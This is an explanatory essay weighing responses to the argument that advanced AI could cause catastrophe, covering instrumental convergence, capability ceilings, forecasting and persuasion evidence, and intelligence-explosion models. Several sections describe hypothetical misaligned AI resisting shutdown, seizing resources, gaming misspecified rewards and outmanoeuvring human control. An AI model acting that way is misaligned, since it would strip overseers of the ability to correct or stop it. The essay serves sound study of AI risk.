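# Whether limits on AI, a balance between good and bad actors, and human control reduce the risk of catastrophe

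## The argument for catastrophe and three responses to it

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a vast scale or leave humans without control over their future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in a 2014 book. It reached a wider public in 2023, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to criticise the industry freely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that critics have answered it mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. Three common answers are that AI's abilities have a limit, that well-meaning people with AI will outpace malicious ones, and that humans will keep control.

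Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for worry to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "extremely powerful" to mean having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. Such AI need not be superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry. The philosophers also have a few thousand years in mind, which gives both premises a long time to come true.

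"Destroy" is also a loose term. It covers extinction, near-extinction (a population that stays drastically reduced for thousands of years) and a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Existential risk is the risk of any of these outcomes, though a loss of autonomy counts only if it is permanent. Swoboda and colleagues instead proposed keeping "existential" for extinction, after finding that people on both sides of the debate used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

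Catastrophe is the wider term and covers harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, or a lasting loss of humanity's ability to run its own affairs. If AI systems permanently governed the world but left people comfortable private lives, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne would not count that as existential, but it would be a catastrophe under this definition.

They allow for a weaker argument, in which the reader replaces the destruction of humanity with the deaths of millions. Its premises are that AI systems will become capable enough that they, or people using them, could cause a catastrophe, and that if they become that capable, a catastrophe will follow. This version is harder to answer because a pandemic that killed ten million people would confirm its conclusion, and a reply that rules out extinction may not rule out such a pandemic.

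### Three routes to harm

The first route is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with the help of an AI system, which needs no goals of its own. Biological and chemical weapons are the standard worry. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. They also worry that a model that explains expert knowledge to anyone increases the number of people who could attempt an attack.

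On the second route, a misaligned AI seizes power. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) retells the case of an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because its trainers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

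In the third route, people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, with no attacker or rebellion involved. Grace's (2022) outline of the standard argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes a gradual path in which AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are better than people at getting them.

Misuse of AI could also lead to an AI takeover. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks the simplest way for an AI to acquire a drive to preserve itself is for someone who would welcome AI rule to give it one. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he treats this as a real possibility.

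### Why critics expect conflict with a misaligned AI

The second route does not require an AI that hates people. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system that has been switched off can reach almost none. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown, resist changes to its goal, and acquire electricity, chips and money that people want for other things. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate goals serve very many final ones. It is usually paired with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, so nobody can count on a clever system to be kind. Bengio adds that bargains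 between rivals hold only while neither side is confident of beating the other, and a superintelligence might well be confident of winning.

The main objection to this reasoning is that most statements of instrumental convergence amount only to the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad distinguishes this from two further claims: that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires the last of these. Money serves most of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole.

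Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea mathematically in 2021. In a simple version of their model, an agent can enter a large room with many onward moves, a smaller room, or a shutdown state that leads only back to itself. For any assignment of rewards to the states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour the large room over shutdown as favour shutdown over the large room. The same holds for the small room. This is because options are useful under most rewards, and shutdown removes them.

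Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep for ever but can never leave. The same counting implies that most agents would enter Dreamland. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting shuffled rewards is a poor guide to what agents do. This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to the informal point about coffee, which never relied on counting.

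Tarsney takes a position between the camps. He models agents as maximising expected utility, draws their final goals at random, and shows that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal. He also proves that no such definition can rank every set of options an agent might face, so the result makes no prediction in many situations. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If that is right, the two premises are linked, because evidence that AI will stay weak also reduces the reason to expect that it will fight. Misuse and gradual loss of influence do not depend on instrumental convergence, so objections to it do not address those risks.

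### The three responses as arguments

The response from a capability ceiling denies the first premise.

1. There is a level of ability that no AI system can exceed, whatever the effort.
2. That level lies below the least capability that would allow a catastrophe by any route.
3. So neither AI systems nor people using them will be able to cause a catastrophe that way.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Limits of some kind surely exist. Grace notes that no machine can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, and that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. But a limit protects us only if it is low enough in the domains that matter. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this story "technical plateau", and on their strict reading it must rule out destruction by terrorists with AI as well as by a rogue system. A slowdown in progress would not satisfy step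 1, though it might allow time for other protections.

Competitive balance grants the first premise and denies the second.

1. Most of the people and organisations that control powerful AI systems mean well.
2. Their systems do what they intend.
3. With more AI on their side, they can block or contain any attack before it becomes a catastrophe.
4. So powerful AI will exist without a catastrophe.

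Bengio reports the popular form of this view, which is that if everyone had their own artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task), the good AIs would win because there are more good people. He does not dispute that good people outnumber bad ones, but he doubts steps 2 and 3. An owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's system behaves well, and a majority offers little protection when the attacker has a large advantage. He gives the example of an attacker who develops a pathogen in secret and releases it all at once, while the defenders still have to find a cure.

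Human control also grants the first premise and denies the second.

1. People will notice when an AI system, or someone using it, is heading towards a catastrophe.
2. They will be able to stop or correct the system in time.
3. They will choose to do so.
4. So powerful AI will exist without a catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular, related argument under the name "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Its critics mostly dispute step 2, arguing that a superintelligent system could anticipate and counter attempts to control it. Step 3 deserves more attention than it gets, because the people able to shut the system down may profit from leaving it on, or may be the ones doing the harm.

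Two further responses are easy to confuse with these. One is that AI will be aligned, meaning that powerful systems will exist but their goals will not lead them to destroy people. Fairly weak alignment would be enough. For example, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine systems whose only goals concern obscure mathematics and which leave humanity alone. Alignment differs from human control, which has to work when a system's goals are wrong. The other response is that humanity will ban dangerous AI. This denies the first premise, as the ceiling response does, but a ban holds only while rivals keep agreeing to it.

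| Response | Premise it denies | Misuse | Misaligned AI seizes power | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | First | Works if the ceiling lies below what attackers need | Works if AI cannot outmanoeuvre people | Works if AI stays too weak to replace people widely |
| Competitive balance | Second | Main target | Works if enough other AI systems stay loyal | Does not apply: there is no attacker to defeat |
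| Human control | Second | Partial: a malicious owner is also a human in control | Main target | Works only if people use the control they have |
| Alignment | Second | Partial: an obedient system may obey a criminal | Main target | Partial: people may still hand decisions to well-behaved systems |
| Ban | First | Works while the ban holds | Works while the ban holds | Works while the ban holds |

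Step 2 of competitive balance implicitly assumes that some AIs are aligned, so someone who concedes that alignment may fail cannot then count on good AIs for protection. A stand-off between several misaligned systems would not need that step. Cappelen and colleagues treat such a stand-off as a limit case of oversight, the monitoring and disabling of dangerous systems. Oversight is one of their four layers of safety, along with technical plateau, a ban and alignment. Any one of these would save humanity if it held, and their illustrative estimates of the chance that all four fail range from 0.01% to about 66%.

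### Zero risk, small risk and manageable risk

"There is nothing to worry about" can mean that the risk of catastrophe is zero, that it is small, or that people can manage it. Of the three responses, only a limit on AI could reduce the risk to zero, and only if the limit were low enough to rule out every route to catastrophe. A balance between good and bad actors or human control could at best make the risk small, because both rely on defences that sometimes fail.

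Faults in the argument for catastrophe do not show that the risk is zero. Grace calls her objections gaps and allows that somebody may be able to fill them. Thorstad concludes that the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish what the argument needs. That is a reason for lower confidence, but it leaves open whether AI systems will seek power. A United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm from AI, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). This warning counts against anyone who claims the risk is zero, but it does not help estimate whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

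A claim that the risk is small should state a probability and the period it covers. Bengio cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher put 5% on AI causing extinction-level harm. He trusts the figure only "to some extent", but thinks it is far too high to dismiss as a bet on a tiny probability. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade and about 63% over a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues are pessimistic about oversight partly because they consider a long period, so a reader who cares mainly about the next few decades should give their pessimism less weight.

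The claim that the risk is small today is separate. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. They also found that these capabilities were improving, and thought that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue or accelerate.

Calling the risk manageable means that it would be small if companies and governments did certain things. Evidence that a safeguard works in a test supports that claim, but does not show that anyone will pay for the safeguard or keep it in place under competition. Bengio thinks that enough investment in safety research, regulation and treaties could contain both misuse and loss of control, but that the current race is producing far too little of it.

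## Whether intelligence has a ceiling near the human level

If AI capability has a ceiling low enough to protect people, the most obvious place for it is the level of the best humans. Arguments for a ceiling at that level often conflate three claims: that no single scale can rank intelligence, that intelligence has a maximum, and that more intelligence stops adding power beyond some point.

Intelligence might have no single scale, it might have a maximum, and extra intelligence might stop being useful beyond some point, but none of these claims implies the others. Nobody can say whether a champion sprinter or a champion weightlifter is the better athlete, but machines can still run faster or lift more than either of them, so the lack of a single ranking doesn't limit either skill. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is a true maximum, but it doesn't provide a scale for intelligence in general,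 and players keep benefiting from practice until they reach it. A chess program that already beats every opponent can go on improving for years without winning any more games, so ability can keep growing after it stops being useful. The lack of a single scale therefore doesn't reduce the risk by itself. A maximum, or a point where extra intelligence stops being useful, would help only if it came at a low enough level.

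### The argument from power and tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to drop the word "intelligence" from the debate. They think it is too ill-defined to measure on one dimension, especially across species. They argue that risk depends instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human power has grown enormously since ancestral times while human bodies and brains have barely changed, so they conclude that the growth came from knowledge and tools. They see AI as another tool, and think there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

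Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, so they are not claiming that AI will hit a ceiling. They describe the danger in two steps, in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They hope to prevent the first step by keeping very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Their overall position is therefore a version of the human control response.

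Comparing AI with people who use AI is less reassuring than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. A team whose human member only passes on the machine's moves will never be weaker than the machine, but that person can't judge whether a move is a mistake. The comparison also offers no reassurance about misuse, because if people get their power from tools, a better tool makes a terrorist more powerful too.

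Their argument includes something close to a human-level ceiling, but it applies task by task. They expect relatively few real-world cognitive tasks to resemble chess, where human limits, notably speed, let machines far outperform people. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools and keep control of the overall system. In many other tasks, they think, chance limits performance and humans are already near that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

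### Irreducible error

Irreducible error is the part of a forecaster's error that skill can't remove, because the outcome depends partly on chance. It is easy to see in the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. The score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and no available information could sharpen that figure. A perfect forecaster says 70%. She scores 0.09 when the event happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 when it doesn't (0.7 squared), so on average she scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22, and someone who says 90% averages 0.25. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is:

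p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Skill affects only the (q − p)² part, and the rest is the floor. The person who said 60% is within 0.01 of the best possible score, so even a superintelligence could beat her only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are in this situation.

But the floor depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose deeper investigation could sort these 70% events into two equal groups, one where the event happens 95% of the time and one where it happens 45% of the time. A forecaster who did this work would average about 0.15 (the mean of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55), well below the old floor of 0.21, because some of what looked like chance was missing information. So a good human record can't establish that humans are near the floor, and the only practical test is whether anyone does better.

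### The reply that nothing marks out the human level

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies to both the argument about scales and the argument about irreducible error. The group, which forecasts AI progress, disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly, but its reply to these two arguments doesn't depend on that question.

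The group's argument about scales borrows from a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, is ill-defined across species, but a jumbo jet is still plainly larger than a human, because the hard cases don't matter when the gap is wide. One hard case is a snake forty feet long and six inches wide, which might count as larger or smaller than a person depending on whether one measures length, weight or volume. Another is a person standing on a train, who is in a sense larger than the train.

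This argument works against anyone who concludes that no machine could be far more intelligent than us because intelligence has no single scale. It is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who raise the problem of scales mainly to shift the discussion from intelligence to power. The AI Futures Project itself isn't sure how much of the dispute depends on it.

The group agrees that some error is irreducible, but sees no reason why the minimum should be at the human level. Humans differ greatly in skill, and in many fields someone has surpassed the person everyone thought was the limit. The group suggests that an observer would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. Evolution on the savanna also didn't select for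 forecasting scores, so it would be a coincidence if humans had reached the best possible score.

That is a good reason not to treat the best performance so far as the best possible, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. A record can keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts as it nears a true limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room may be small. Many of its examples of past progress are better tools and better ways of combining people's judgements, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say humans have always advanced. The two sides disagree about whether the next improvement will still need people.

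### AI against expert forecasters

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, AI systems were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the most direct comparison since 2024. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't get a bot into the team. It then combined each side's forecasts. The professionals had three days per question and could confer, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

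The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a question that resolves "yes", it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals said 80%, the bots said 70% and the event happened, the bots score about −13. A score of zero means a tie. Wilson (2026) updated the series on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

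| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935) |

An average of −20 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. By summer 2026, the bots' equivalent figure was 69.8%. Individual professionals still have a small edge. Four of them beat every bot in the summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

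The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system's results on the benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported the same for several more systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Many of those questions concern one-off events, which require more judgement than extending a data series. The institute said the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

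Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, from individuals who mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams. The company also pointed out that ForecastBench gives AI systems the market price on some questions, and that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies the market can look as skilled as an expert without being able to forecast by itself. The first objection mostly doesn't apply to the Metaculus rounds, where the professionals' forecasts are current and they work as a team, and those rounds also ended in a near tie.

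Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the bots have only just reached it, and they would get the same scores if they were on their way past the human level. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander, a writer who often disagrees with the pair, calls their forecasting prediction a great test case. He says that if AI levels off near the best humans, the pair may also be right about persuasion and research, but if it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. In July 2026, he expected the answer to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. The last two Metaculus rounds don't settle the question, because the change between them was too small to distinguish from noise.

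Some evidence suggests that forecasting performance is already near its limit. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters, human and AI, that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. On the market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. One would expect this result if prices already contain nearly everything that anyone could know, but also if the forecasters lacked the skill to find what the market had missed.

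Forecasts about AI, however, suggest that the best human forecasters could still be more accurate on this subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts did better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026. In November, Anthropic's model Claude helped find a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported. That event alone is weak evidence, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeatedly missing in the same direction is an avoidable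 error. The AI forecasters made the same mistake, so there is no sign that they avoid this error.

AI also hasn't matched people on every kind of forecast. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a rise in crime if a city cuts its police budget, and planning requires answers to such questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did much worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters.

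### Equal accuracy can still bring more power

Even if AI's accuracy has a ceiling near the human level, its power may not. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes and drew on 212 sources. A panel of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, changed his mind partly for this reason. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that humans often use judgement as a shortcut around analysis that would take too long, and that AI can do the analysis. He isn't neutral, since he works with an AI forecasting company, Preseen, but his new view does contradict his old one. His point also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed rarely matters. Forecasting an election doesn't require fast reactions, but a forecaster who can read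 a week's worth of documents in half an hour still has an advantage.

The same field offers an example of returns that run out. A founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander asked whether it could multiply its money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. The AI was as skilled as before, but it had little left to win. This is an observable case of the third claim, that more intelligence eventually stops bringing more power. However, it covers only one market, and the AI made $2 million before reaching the limit.

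### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is harder to use because few experiments test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They make the same complaint about an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. In others, they were asked to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. Neither is much like persuading an employee to hand over a password or a laboratory worker to break the rules.

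The largest trials since then have the same limitation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far people's stated agreement moved. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Fairly simple methods were still increasing persuasiveness, which is some evidence against a nearby ceiling. But participants had nothing at stake when they changed their stated view of a policy, and the experiments compared models and methods with one another rather than with trained human persuaders.

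In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had about 1,200 people take a quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed the AI's suggestions about eight percentage points more often than the humans' suggestions, and they earned less on the quiz when the AI argued for wrong answers.

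Whether this counts against the prediction depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. The quiz takers lost money, but they thought they were improving their chances, so they weren't persuaded to accept a loss they could see. Fraud usually works the same way, and a definition that excluded deception would leave out much of what people fear. But the stakes were small, the quiz takers had little reason to be suspicious, and the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no professional training. The result shows that a 2024 model could out-persuade such people at low stakes, but the prediction about trained persuaders and serious personal losses remains largely untested.

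Average effects may also be the wrong thing to measure. An attacker who needs one insider's help can approach thousands of people and has to persuade only the most persuadable one. An AI no more persuasive than a skilled human could still find that person more easily, because it can hold all the conversations at once.

### Mathematics and simple questions

The clearest evidence that the best human performance is not a general limit comes from mathematics. As recently as June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the top AI model had solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in the First Proof test, short of what top mathematicians could do.

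*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 18 October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. By 19 October, there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

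On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Both add up products of entries, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, which makes shortcuts possible. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs came with Lean versions. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

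Specialists had worked on these problems for decades, with every available tool, and had not solved them. So in at least this kind of reasoning, AI has gone beyond what humans had managed. However, the proofs do not give a success rate, because companies publish the problems their models solve but not all the ones they attempt. First Proof is better for measuring a success rate because it has a fixed set of questions, though its result is from before the autumn.

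Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their argument never covered mathematics. Proving a theorem involves no chance, so it has no irreducible error, and they allowed for a few exceptions such as chess. That reply is consistent with what they wrote, but research mathematics is much broader than a board game. If it is also an exception, there are more exceptions than "relatively few" suggests.

AI remains oddly unreliable on questions that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers,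 and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

The choice of questions makes the models look somewhat worse than a random sample of easy ones would. Even so, small error rates matter in long tasks. A system that gets each of twenty steps right 97% of the time, and can't notice or correct its mistakes, completes all twenty only 54% of the time. The results support the claim that no single scale can rank intelligence, since a model can prove a theorem that no specialist could and then misread a picture. But they do not show a ceiling, because a model's weakest skill limits it only on tasks that need that skill, and only if nobody can check the work and try again.

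Mathematics, too, is special because the work can be checked. A model can try thousands of approaches to a proof, and a program like Lean can reject the wrong ones using little compute. Developers can also use the results of these checks to train the next model. Success of this kind shows that AI can search and reason beyond the human level when it gets quick, reliable feedback, but not that it can choose a worthwhile goal, judge a novel situation, or carry out a plan whose results take a year to appear. Forecasting is an intermediate case, because every forecast can eventually be checked but the outcome can take months to arrive. AI has reached roughly the human level in forecasting without clearly passing it.

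Dangerous tasks also differ in how easily an AI can practise them, whether or not they require superhuman ability. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within moments, and an AI can practise on copies. Someone developing a pathogen has to wait for slow and expensive experiments, and someone planning to seize a country may get only one attempt. The autumn's proofs are therefore much stronger evidence against a human-level ceiling on hacking than against one on biological weapons or political takeovers.

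## Whether AI progress will slow before it becomes dangerous

Even if AI has no ceiling, it might improve slowly enough for people to prepare for each new danger. A slowdown would help little unless people used the extra time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss two problems that many people expect AI developers to face: a shortage of human-written text for training and the need for new designs. They suggest that both matter more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years.

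### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known reason to expect AI progress to speed up. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could design a still better one, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against a strong version of this idea, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than its creators. A *Summary* of the paper gives two of his main objections. First, good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Drug and agricultural research, for example, have had rapidly diminishing returns on spending, and even a small decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. Second,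 a process can't run faster than its slowest part, so a single bottleneck could stop the rapid growth in intelligence.

Thorstad also finds little positive evidence for the hypothesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he objects that many of Bostrom's examples describe AI improving rapidly without giving evidence that it will. Other examples, he says, restate the conclusion, such as the suggestion that we could be only one software insight away from an explosion.

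El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good wrote. This is true but weak evidence against one, because Good's argument starts from a machine that can do the work of AI researchers, and for nearly all of those sixty years no machine came close.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find is stronger, but it doesn't show that progress will slow either. Each improvement could be harder to find than the last and still arrive sooner, if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty. Deciding which grows faster requires a model.

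### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system. Let R be research effort. A standard model from the economics of growth says:

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the rate of progress from the same effort.

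While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does it, R grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The condition for speeding up is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β. This ratio, the returns to AI research, is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

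Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts six months. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if λ is 0.7.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time for three doublings (8 times as efficient) | 16 months | 18 months | 22 months |
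| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 35 months | 60 months | 182 months |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in all three columns, so Thorstad's objection can't rule out an explosion without an estimate of r. But the model can't be right forever, because with r at 1.2 it predicts infinite efficiency after about 46 months. At some point r has to fall below 1, and the important question is how far software improves before then.

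The difference between an explosion and a slowdown is also small at first. After three doublings, an eightfold improvement, the fast case is only six or seven months ahead of the slow one. If the catastrophe threshold (the least capability that would allow a catastrophe by a given route) lies within that range, people would have about as little time to prepare in either case. Whether r is above 1 matters much more if the threshold is a thousandfold improvement away. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses the philosophers' criticism, reaches the compatible conclusion that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

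### Estimating the returns to research

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the common way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort that produced it. Both rates are hard to determine precisely.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures gains in training efficiency at a small scale. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, doubling every 13 months.

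Deciding what counts as research effort is harder, and the choice can move r from one side of 1 to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their 2025 essay that the number of AI papers was doubling in under two years. If papers are the measure, r is at most about 1.8. But AI research also uses computing power, and Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on it has been growing about threefold a year. If that spending is the measure, r is about 0.6. These are rough illustrations, since the figures cover different periods and much of OpenAI's computing power serves customers.

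Davidson also examines the possible error of crediting software for gains that may be partly due to extra computing power. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run 4 times as efficient. Companies have been making their training runs larger every year, which may have increased the gains from such improvements. If AI took over research quickly, the supply of chips would hardly change in the meantime, and the part of the gain that depends on larger runs would disappear.

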